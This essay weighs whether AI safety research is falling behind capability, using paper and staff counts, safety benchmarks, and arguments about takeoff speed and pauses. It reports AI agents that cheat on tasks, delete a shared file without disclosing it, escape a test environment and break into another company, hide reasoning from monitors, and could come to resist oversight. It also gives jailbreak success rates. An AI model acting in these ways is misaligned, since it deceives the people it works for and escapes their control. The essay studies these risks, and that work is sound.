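Some measures of the lag compare inputs, meaning the people, money and papers that go into safety research and into making AI more capable. Others compare rates of improvement, such as how quickly AI gets better at programming and how quickly it becomes less likely to cheat. A third measure, the *safety gap*, is the difference between the safety methods that AI of a given capability needs and those available when it arrives. The first two don't account for how much safety the AI needs.

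Two hypothetical systems show how far these measures can diverge. One summarises meetings, and its users accept a bad mistake in one summary out of a hundred. The other helps a laboratory study dangerous viruses, and its owners require that it give dangerous help to the wrong person no more than once in ten million requests.

| | Meeting summariser | Virus research assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff working on safety | 1% | 50% |
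| Capability improved this year | tenfold | twofold |
| Failure rate improved this year | twofold | twofold |
| Highest acceptable failure rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| Actual failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Safety gap | none | fails 1,000 times too often |

The share of research staff working on safety and the speed of safety progress relative to capabilities don't show whether a system is safe enough. A developer could do badly on both measures with a summariser that is already ten times more reliable than its users need. The developer of a virus assistant could put half its research staff on safety and improve safety as fast as capability, and still have safeguards that are nowhere near good enough.

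The requirement can also change. If the virus assistant handles ten times as many requests and its owners accept no more failures a year than before, the acceptable failure rate falls to a tenth. New abilities also create new requirements. For example, developers didn't need to stop a chatbot from breaking out of a test environment until AI could write working attacks on other computers.

The amount of effort spent on a problem also does not show how close a field is to solving it. In the 1850s Elisha Otis's small firm made lifts much safer with a brake that held the car if the rope broke, while forty years of well-funded research by thousands of scientists did not produce a vaccine against HIV.

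### Counting papers

Estimates of safety's share of AI research range from 2% to about 12%, largely because they count different things. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported the lowest, which comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory and covers all AI research. For papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021, the figure was 5%. The highest comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which found 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI. Reliability is a broad category that could include a paper on stopping a medical chatbot from inventing drug doses, which a count focused on AI with the wrong goals would leave out.

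The newest figures cover three large machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS.

| Year | Accepted safety papers | Other accepted papers | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

The number of safety papers has grown more than a hundredfold since 2019, while the number of other papers has roughly quadrupled. Safety research is still a small part of the field. A language model classified the papers from their titles and abstracts, so it may have misclassified some borderline ones. Some of the growth may also come from authors being more inclined to describe their work as safety research now that there is demand for it.

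Safety research covers its topics very unevenly. Of the 2,328 safety papers from all eight years, 657 were about interpretability, which studies how a model works inside. Only nine were about control, which develops precautions designed to work even if a model acts to evade them. Much safety work appears as preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, so there is more research on control than this count includes. Still, if the most capable systems turn out to need control, hundreds more papers on other subjects might hardly reduce the safety gap.

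*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to classify AI companies' publications as safety or non-safety based on their titles. It found that safety's share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. The count was rough. It included only 59 posts from OpenAI and 86 from Anthropic, and gave a major research project the same weight as a short update. Anthropic may have kept up its safety work while publishing more on other topics.

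### Counting people and money

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 620 people worked full-time on technical safety research and 489 on AI safety policy, governance and advocacy. Technical staff had grown by about 21% a year. AI companies have grown faster. OpenAI, for example, grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025.

So safety research seems to be catching up in number of papers but falling further behind in number of people. This conflict probably arises largely because the headcount covers organisations known for AI safety, while most safety papers now come from elsewhere. Researchers could retrieve the full text of 954 of the 2026 conference papers on safety, and only 150 of these had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders they were tracking. A commenter on the headcount similarly objected that many university researchers work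 on safety without belonging to a safety organisation. The list also has smaller errors, such as one organisation that appears twice, with 10 staff and then with 40.

Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, put the number of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI at roughly 373 of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI. Half a year earlier, the field analysis had listed only 15 technical safety staff and 10 governance staff there. OpenAI is unlikely to have increased its safety staff eightfold in that time, so the two counts were probably based on very different definitions. The 3.4% is also a share of all employees, including salespeople and lawyers, so safety's share of researchers is probably higher.

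Money is the hardest input to count. Globaia's *Artificial Intelligence Observatory* puts spending on capability at a very rough 200 to 1,200 times spending on safety, depending on what one includes. Much of the capability spending goes on chips and data centres, so the two budgets would be far apart even if equal numbers of people worked on each. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of an international meeting that Singapore organised to help safety research keep pace, forecasts that this year's investment in AI will exceed the GDP of one of the world's 30 largest economies.

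More money might not help much at first. Attendees of the Summit on Existential Security in February 2026 broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talent, not funding.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

One way to measure progress in safety research is to check whether AI systems score better on safety benchmarks. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that this measure was misleading for many benchmarks.

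*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* summarizes a study that compared language models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. The researchers collected dozens of models' scores on ordinary tests of ability and calculated the single scale that best captured the differences between the models. This gave each model an overall capability score. They then measured how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with the capability scores. According to the summary, the correlation was high for about half of the benchmarks.

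Truthfulness scores generally rose with capability, because models that know more tend to give more true answers. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher truthfulness score as progress on safety, which the paper's title calls "safetywashing." Bias scores followed capability much less closely, and more capable models did worse on a test that rewards models for not knowing how to make weapons.

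These results weaken claims of progress in safety research, but they don't imply that AI is getting more dangerous. If larger models are more truthful, their users benefit even if no one did safety research, and the safety gap in truthfulness may close by itself. AI Impacts excluded such gains in its surveys by defining safety research as work that reduces risks "beyond what is already accomplished" by making AI more capable. The properties that need dedicated research are those that stay the same or get worse as capability rises.

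*Safetywashing* warns that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety benchmark good. A test that scored models at random would also have a low correlation. The findings also come from open models released in 2024 or earlier, so some of the correlations may have changed since then.

Newer tests make it harder to score well through general ability or excessive caution. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones of the same type. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first half and zero on the second. The index charts safety against general intelligence to show whether safety simply tracks intelligence. It covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out subjects such as manipulation, where the right answer is a matter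 of judgement. It also measures how a model responds to bad requests from people, which provides little evidence of what the model might do on its own initiative.

### Cheating in 0.8% or 62.8% of runs

The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on their own initiative during ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

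| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

How often models cheat on this benchmark seems to depend a good deal on what developers do in training, so the benchmark is probably not just another measure of capability. The seven models that cheated least, out of 20, all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are also among the most capable. But Gemini 4 is also one of the strongest model families, and Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, cheated almost as rarely as Astra did.

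This is encouraging, because it suggests that cheating doesn't have to increase with capability and that methods for reducing it already exist. But other developers may not know these methods or bother to use them. If a developer releases a model that cheats in half its runs, more research elsewhere won't necessarily solve that safety problem. The research may have succeeded and the developer ignored it, although people sometimes describe this as safety research falling behind.

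The low rates are less reassuring when AI is used on a large scale, since an agent that cheated in 0.8% of tasks would cheat 8,000 times in a million similar ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences, which could range from a skipped test in a hobbyist's program to the deletion of a hospital's records. Twenty-five scenarios also can't cover everything agents do, and a developer could train a model to avoid familiar kinds of cheating without making it more honest. In July, the UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported cheating in all of the institute's tests of AI capabilities.

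Gray Swan also pays people to attack models' safeguards. In its November competition, 0.3% of attackers' messages got past the safeguards of the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, compared with 11.4% for the least resistant, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If every message had the same independent 0.3% chance, someone who sent 500 would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attacks are less uniform. Only 1,179 of 4,508 participants broke any model, but together they did so more than 157,000 times. Most people gave up or lacked the skill, while those who found a working attack could often repeat it. Safeguards like these may be enough to stop casual misuse but not a skilled attacker who needs to succeed only once.

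All these tests also have a selection problem. They mostly cover models that companies have decided to release, so they can miss a safety gap in the most advanced models.

### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the models had been difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

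The sources addressed the safety gap directly, saying that particular systems exist and the methods for controlling them do not, rather than comparing budgets or growth rates. They also gave a reason faster progress in capability could create more safety work. Much of the recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and earns rewards for passing tests. But a more capable model is also better at finding ways to earn the reward without doing the task. Anthropic reported in August that models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. Mills's sources added that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them.

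OpenAI's record illustrates the difference between released and unreleased models. In July some of its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. By December OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate on Gray Swan's list. It may have made real progress in between, it may be good at keeping its worst-behaved models from the public, or both.

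Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic denied to Axios that there was a problem. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage. It had already delayed part of a recent model's training to allow more time for security. Anthropic also rejected the idea that a model is safe as long as it stays inside the company. This matters because some employees want to reserve the most advanced models for internal use, and a company that did so could still use those models to build their successors.

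The report doesn't show how common these fears are. Its two dozen sources are few compared with the two companies' staff, and some may not be employees. People who are worried also have more reason to call a journalist. A survey of everyone who had worked with the unreleased models would be better evidence. Still, the companies' replies make it hard to dismiss the sources as a few disgruntled people.

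### What the wider field said in 2023

The broadest evidence on researchers' opinions of safety work is AI Impacts' survey of conference authors. In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more, up from 49% in 2016 and 68% in 2022. Grace and colleagues found no difference when they changed the question's examples of safety research to include work on bias.

Answering "more" was a modest demand, though, because respondents were comparing their ideal with the current level. In 2023, only 1.5% of papers at the three conferences were about safety, so someone who thought 3% would be plenty should have answered "more". The share has since passed 8%, and some of the 70% who wanted more may now be satisfied.

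AI Impacts also described a problem raised by Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

These answers can be consistent. A researcher may think that the problem is serious but that nobody can make much progress on it until more advanced systems exist, just as it would have been hard to design airport security in 1890. That position is less reasonable now than it was in 2023, because researchers can study cheating in systems that people use every day. Other respondents may have thought that their own research mattered more. The 70% and 31% figures also come from different questions. Safety research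 includes much more than Russell's problem, so a respondent could want more of it without ranking that problem above everything else.

Respondents seemed less alarmed in other answers to the same survey. More than half (55%) said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. Asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 39% chose faster than the current pace and 35% chose slower. Support for more safety research was therefore much broader than support for slowing down. Respondents were pessimistic about one kind of safety, with about 61% thinking it unlikely that users of a typical advanced AI in 2028 would be able to know its true reasons for a decision.

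### Whether alignment is becoming tractable

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI pursue the goals people intend, disagree about how their work is going. Jan Leike of Anthropic argued in January 2026 that alignment was still unsolved but increasingly looked solvable. His colleague Evan Hubinger had written two months earlier that it remained a hard, unsolved problem. In September, according to Mills, Anthropic's alignment lead wrote that AI development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

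Despite their different conclusions, Leike and Hubinger both thought the models of the time were fairly well aligned. Hubinger worried that the hardest part of alignment was still to come, because people could check most of what those models did but might be unable to check the work of systems more capable than themselves. Leike put much of his hope in AI that could take over alignment research. The main question is whether methods that work on today's models will keep working, or will at least produce AI trustworthy enough to find better ones.

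Attendees at the February summit had the same argument. Some thought that alignment could be solvable and that developers had already dealt with much of the worrying behaviour in models trained by reinforcement learning. Others thought current models were misaligned in ways that would be disastrous if the models were more capable. They also disagreed about whether using AI to do alignment research was a realistic strategy, since it would work only if people could tell good alignment research from research that was convincing but wrong.

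### How far to trust safety researchers

Safety researchers' reports on what current methods can do deserve considerable weight, whether the news is good or bad. Researchers regularly see these methods succeed or fail, and the feedback can be quick, since an attacker may break a new safeguard within days. Experts on takeoff lack this practice and feedback because nobody has seen a takeoff. Safety researchers' forecasts about AI far more capable than people are also untested, and researchers who know the present methods equally well make opposite forecasts.

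Safety researchers also have a stake in the answer, because their funding, status and sense of purpose depend on other people thinking the problem is important and unsolved. Those at AI companies also have an opposing interest, since their employer wants customers and regulators to believe its models are under control. If an Anthropic researcher says alignment looks solvable, the field seems less in need of help, but the company's plans seem more responsible. These interests don't cancel out exactly, and we can't tell which way they have biased someone's judgement just from knowing that the person has them.

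The summit's survey gives some evidence against the idea that the safety community exaggerates the technical problem to pay for its own research. When asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, only 15% of attendees included technical safety research, which ranked tenth of 14, well below advocacy and policy. On average, attendees also leaned very slightly towards spending *less* on the danger of a takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI later. Many attendees work in policy, though, so this isn't quite a case of technical researchers turning down money.

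Counting both a person's takeoff forecast and their claim that safety can't keep up as evidence may also count the same opinion twice. The person may mean that safety methods are poor, or may think the methods are improving well but expect capabilities to explode. In the second case, the claim is partly a takeoff forecast and is no more reliable than that person's other takeoff forecasts. Hubinger's remark in September was about the speed of development. An engineer's report that a particular model got out of a particular test environment describes an event, and it can be worth believing even if the engineer is wrong about the future.

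## Whether the gap makes concern warranted

Even if safety research is behind, it takes more to show that anyone should worry about it. The argument from a safety gap to concern has four premises:

1. Adequate safety methods may not exist when dangerous AI arrives.
2. A fast takeoff leaves less time to develop them.
3. Without them, serious harm is likely enough to matter.
4. Effort now makes that harm less likely.

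Only one of these mentions takeoff. Someone who expects a slow takeoff can drop it and still argue for concern from the other three.

### Safety that improves along with capability

Customer demand for safety methods is one reason to doubt that they will be missing. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. They find that careful self-driving car companies have done best. Waymo leads on safety, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They also expect organisations to give AI important work only after it has done well on less important work. For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws, its owners would switch it off and redesign it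 long before they let it run a factory.

Market feedback works best when failures are easy to see and to blame on the product. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that it has worked badly for social media, where researchers still argue about which harms the platforms caused. An AI that behaved well only during testing would also pass its early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem, and point out that better AI helps detect it and that developers can inspect the internals of their own systems. But before any customer has tried an AI company's strongest model, the company can use it to help build the next one, so market feedback may come too late.

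Narayanan and Kapoor don't think developers have solved alignment. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay they wrote with the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes an intelligence explosion. Both sides agreed that AI would remain misaligned on its current path, often in ways that tests don't detect, but they disagreed about whether other controls can make up for this. The *AI 2027* team thinks such controls can work for weaker AI but will fail as AI becomes superhuman. The first premise is therefore less controversial than the argument over takeoff might suggest.

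### A shortfall in invented numbers

A simple model shows how a fast takeoff affects the gap. Suppose that making AI safe at some dangerous level of capability takes 100 units of work. Researchers have done 40 units and add 8 a year, and AI will reach that level in 5 years. By then they will have done 80 units, 20 short of what is needed.

If automated research compresses the last three years of capability progress into six months, the dangerous AI arrives two and a half years sooner, when researchers have done only 60 of the 100 units of safety work needed. The shortfall is then 40 units. But if AI also speeds up safety work sixfold, researchers do three years' worth in those six months, and the shortfall returns to 20.

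| What happens in the last three years of progress | Work done | Missing if safety takes 60 | Missing if it takes 100 | Missing if it takes 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing speeds up | 80 | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| Capability speeds up sixfold, safety work does not | 60 | 0 | 40 | 140 |
| Both speed up sixfold | 80 | 0 | 20 | 120 |
| Capability speeds up sixfold, but only half of safety work does | 70 | 0 | 30 | 130 |
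| Capability speeds up sixfold, safety work elevenfold | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The shortfall depends on how much safety work speeds up relative to capability. In the bottom row, a fast takeoff leaves people safer than a slow one because safety work gains more from automation than capability does. Nobody knows which row is right, but Ord thinks the opposite case is more likely because he expects automation to favour the processes that create risk.

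The amount of work that safety requires matters even more. If it takes 60 units, researchers finish in time in every row. If it takes 200, they are at least 100 short in every row, and slowing the takeoff would reduce the shortfall only slightly. Takeoff speed makes the most difference when the requirement is in between. Two people who agree on takeoff speed can still disagree about the danger because one expects safety to take 60 units of work and the other expects 200.

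OpenAI's 2023 safety framework warned that a burst of AI progress could "outstrip our ability to anticipate and react", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. The same article cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, that progress could speed up by a factor of 2 to 20. In the model, if safety work takes 100 units and continues at its old pace, a twofold compression leaves 32 units missing, a sixfold one leaves 40, and a twentyfold one leaves about 43. The shortfall grows little beyond the sixfold case because compression can remove at most the 24 units that the last three years would have supplied. Whether takeoff is fast therefore matters more for safety research than how fast it is.

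The row in which only half of safety work speeds up accounts for work that needs calendar time. AI can write code and analyse data faster, but it can't find out in a week how a system behaves over two years of use. Training inspectors, passing laws and negotiating treaties also take time, even if AI writes good first drafts. In the model, this half of the work would have produced 12 units over three years but produces only 2 in six months. Faster coding can't replace the missing 10 units if they consist of work such as inspections.

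The model is heavily simplified. It measures safety as a total, although a single missing method could make the rest useless. It also allows only two outcomes, safe or unsafe AI, when 90 units out of 100 would probably be much better than 60.

### AI that does the safety research

The hope that safety work will keep pace has some experimental support. Anthropic had its models propose and test hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days. But this problem came with a measure of success, and AI is good at problems like that. Many safety questions have no such measure. If nobody can tell whether a proposed method would restrain an AI more capable than its designers, producing proposals faster doesn't help much.

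The AI that does safety research also has to be trustworthy enough for the job. EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* models this problem quantitatively by dividing the AI labour that builds future AI into two pools. Cooperative labour tends to produce successors that people can oversee and correct, though it also introduces some uncooperative behaviour by accident. Uncooperative labour tends to produce successors that resist oversight and correction.

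With EleutherAI's central settings, uncooperative labour settles at about 25% of the total. EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it admits this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Halving the rate of accidents would bring the share to just under 10%, as would making detection and repair three to six times as effective. EleutherAI considers such values plausible, so the model doesn't predict whether people keep control.

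It does suggest how much time they might have. On a typical failing path, the uncooperative share passes 20% about 1.4 years after AI has doubled the speed of AI development, and on the fastest paths it does so after about five months. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, at least one company may already be near that doubling. However, the calculation assumes that all AI misbehaviour spreads to later systems, which EleutherAI says is not true today. If only a fraction spreads, the uncooperative share stays small.

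The model also casts doubt on the natural plan of letting AI do the safety research and stopping if it starts to misbehave. Observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, but every good path in the model has a bad one that looks almost the same. People following the plan might therefore be unable to tell a warning from ordinary trouble.

### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor have a different reason for thinking there will be time. They argue that AI does most of its good and harm when people use it, and that new technology spreads slowly however fast it improves in the laboratory. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to get much productivity from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working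 hours. AI spreads most slowly in uses where mistakes do the most harm. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, but hospitals that adopted it found that it missed two-thirds of cases.

If this is right, an intelligence explosion inside a data centre could change little in hospitals, courts and power stations, and institutions could adapt to each new use of AI as it came. The deadline in the shortfall model would then depend on when people let AI do dangerous things rather than when AI became able to do them.

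Some dangers could arise before AI is widely adopted, though. AI companies can use their own systems as soon as they have trained them. Criminals and hostile governments don't have to go through an approval process like a hospital's, although Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can use the same AI to find and fix weaknesses first. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so slow diffusion would not have prevented the break-in. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, and armed forces might adopt AI quickly if they feared that a rival would.

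Narayanan and Kapoor made checkable predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Recent results cast doubt on the forecasting prediction. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, ten professional forecasters statistically tied with the ten best bots, after a large human lead in 2025. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This isn't a clear test of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, since they had said in advance that people often give to charity voluntarily, but the result is not reassuring.

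In the joint essay, they also accepted that their view would have failed if, within the next decade, somebody developed and deployed AI that matches top humans at virtually everything. They don't expect this, because they think building such AI requires slow learning from the real world.

### If the case for an explosion is weak

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the argument's premise about takeoff. He gives several reasons to doubt that AI will keep accelerating, including that good ideas get harder to find and that bottlenecks stall most growth. He concludes that nobody should place substantial confidence in the hypothesis without much stronger evidence.

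But Thorstad rejects a demanding hypothesis, that AI will improve itself at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Three years of progress in six months falls far short of that, yet it doubles the shortfall in the model when safety takes 100 units. Someone could accept all of his reasoning and still worry about a temporary burst of progress that ended well before anything like a singularity.

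Thorstad more usefully asks what an argument for catastrophe needs if it does not assume an intelligence explosion. Powerful AI would then emerge more slowly and have rivals, so proponents must explain why people would not notice and react. They must also show that less extraordinary AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale claimed. Thorstad points out that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably not end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. It is therefore not enough to show that AI could cause a financial crisis or misfire weapons.

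This is a good reply to confident claims about extinction but a weaker reply to concern in general, because a disaster that killed 50 million people would matter a great deal even if humanity recovered. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists that Grace and colleagues cite, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

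The likelihood of serious harm is still mostly a matter of judgement. In METR's pilot, experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about extreme events even when they assumed the same acceleration. AI Impacts' respondents rated eleven possible traits of advanced AI in 2043, and the median respondent thought only one was less likely than not, which was that some systems would take actions to attain power. That trait is central to arguments about takeover, so many researchers who expect very capable AI doubt that its capability would lead to danger.

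### Danger without a fast takeoff

Thorstad's question about why people would not react to a slow takeoff has at least two answers. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a takeoff in which people use AI widely for years and still lose control, partly because AI is best at pursuing goals that people can measure. A police force might use it to reduce complaints and reported crime, and end up hiding crime and creating a false sense of security. Companies might raise profits by manipulating customers and regulators. People would get richer for a while, and there might never be a moment when most of them agreed that something had gone wrong.

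The other part is more sudden. Training might produce some systems that seek influence, which would behave well as long as that was the best way to get it. Once society depended on them too heavily to recover, a war or natural disaster could set off many failures at once. Christiano feared that if people dealt well with small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one that alarmed them enough to act. He called fast takeoff a key risk factor but was scared even if people had several years. He thought a fast takeoff would leave the basic problems the same but move them inside a single AI laboratory.

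Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a danger that doesn't require any AI to seek power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. Wages have made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and workers' spending shapes what companies produce. If AI took over most work, most income would no longer go to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that kept humans in charge would lose to those that didn't. People might turn to politics to protect their economic position, but AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics.

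In the shortfall model, this harm could occur even if researchers completed all 100 units of work on making AI do what its owners intend, because the harm would come from those intentions. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning individual systems is not enough, and that nobody has a plausible plan for preventing the harm that would remain.

The argument that governments might neglect citizens whose work they no longer need is based on incentives. The evidence for it is indirect, because no country has yet stopped needing its people's work. Countries with large oil revenues are a rough comparison. Their governments often neglect their citizens, but Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and still is one. Voters who saw the change coming could tax AI profits and share them out while they still had the power to do so. A slow takeoff would give them more time for this,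 which suggests that it is safer than a fast one, though still risky.

### Whether effort now helps

Concern gives little reason to act now if nothing done today would make a difference. Thorstad observes that if dangerous AI is far off, it may work so differently from current systems that today's safety research is irrelevant to it. For example, safety methods for the logic-based expert systems of earlier decades would be of little use for modern neural networks. Later generations should also be richer and better informed, and may have fewer urgent problems competing for their money.

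The strength of this objection depends more on when someone expects dangerous AI than on how fast they expect takeoff to be. It is strong if they expect dangerous AI in 2080 but weak if they expect it in 2029, when it would probably resemble the systems that researchers can study now. Some preparation, such as training government staff to evaluate AI, would also keep much of its value if the technology changed.

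In the shortfall model, researchers facing a slow takeoff could close the 20-unit gap by doing 12 units of work a year instead of 8. If they expected the last three years to shrink to six months, with no help from AI, they would have to do 24 units a year from the start, three times their present pace. The extra effort is worth most when they would otherwise fall just short. It achieves nothing if safety takes only 60 units, and it still leaves a large gap if safety takes 200.

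Safety research can also speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. Narayanan and Kapoor say alignment methods played an important part in turning language models into commercial products. Suppose 60 units of safety research are needed and dangerous AI is five years away. Researchers doing 8 units a year would end up 20 units short. If they did 12 units a year and this brought dangerous AI forward to four years, they would be 12 units short, which is still an improvement. If it brought dangerous AI forward to three years, they would be 24 units short, which is worse than if they had continued at 8 units a year. The usefulness of safety research therefore depends partly on which kind people do.

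### Which response the evidence justifies

Whether concern is warranted depends on the response it is meant to justify, such as attention, research, regulation or a pause. *Warranted concern* here means concern that the evidence justifies as grounds for that response.

A response is worth its cost if

p × r × H > C

where p is the chance of serious harm if nobody responds, r is the share of that chance that the response removes, H is the size of the harm and C is the cost of the response. The table sets the harm at 1,000 and invents the other figures.

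| Response | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Worth it if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from officials and the public | 0.02 | 1% | 0.2% |
| More safety research | 1 | 5% | 2% |
| Regulation | 20 | 20% | 10% |
| A pause | 200 | 50% | 40% |

With these figures, the median estimate in AI Impacts' survey, a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, would justify attention and research but not regulation or a pause. Christiano's estimate of about a 50% chance of a takeover within three years at full speed would justify all four.

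However, the thresholds are sensitive to the other inputs. If the harm were ten times as large, as someone thinking of human extinction might say, every threshold would fall to a tenth, and a 5% chance of harm would be enough to justify a pause. If less careful developers kept working during a pause, so that it removed only 20% of the risk, even certain harm would barely justify it. People who disagree about a pause may therefore agree on the probability of harm but disagree about how large the harm would be, or about whether a pause would work.

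Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation for AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier ones, and poker players can work out the odds from the rules. They argue that nobody has comparable grounds for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the estimates are personal judgements that differ by orders of magnitude. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

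Their first point still leaves governments with a choice to make, because declining to act is also a bet on how large the risk is. But it does help explain why more burdensome responses need better evidence. If the chance of serious harm could be anything from 0.4% to 25%, then on the figures in the table, attention is justified across the whole range, research across most of it, regulation only in the upper part, and a pause nowhere. Narrowing the range could therefore settle whether regulation is justified, though it would hardly affect the case for attention.

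People who agree on little else support some of the same measures. In Asterisk, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team all backed alignment research, independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. CFG's *AI Preparedness* reached a similar position by testing policies for Europe against five scenarios, from a market dominated by a few companies to an arms race between the US and China, and selecting twenty that did well in all of them. A government can adopt measures like these without first deciding who is right about takeoff.

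### The costs of being wrong about a pause

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a pause in which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of AI training runs and restrict dangerous research. People could keep using today's safe AI. Because the countries don't trust one another, the agreement would work only if each could check that the others were complying.

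If the danger turned out to be small, such an agreement would have delayed new medicines and other benefits for nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would increase some risks. Many products would rely on the same few models and share their weaknesses, and only researchers at those organisations would have the access needed for safety work. Enforcement would have to become harsher as training got cheaper.

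If the danger turned out to be large and nobody had paused, the loss could be permanent. An unnecessary pause also does lasting damage, since a treatment delayed by five years comes too late for many patients, but governments can end the pause when they discover the mistake. This difference is a reason to accept weaker evidence for a pause than its harm alone would suggest, but not to accept almost any evidence, because someone can imagine a permanent disaster from nearly every new technology.

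Governments can prepare for a pause in AI development without starting one. Chan and colleagues recommend building the ability to shut down high-stakes AI experiments, and developing tools to verify an international agreement before anyone needs one. These preparations are much less disruptive than stopping AI development, so a lower probability of harm can justify them. They also carry risks. EleutherAI warns that whoever can halt all AI development holds a huge amount of power.

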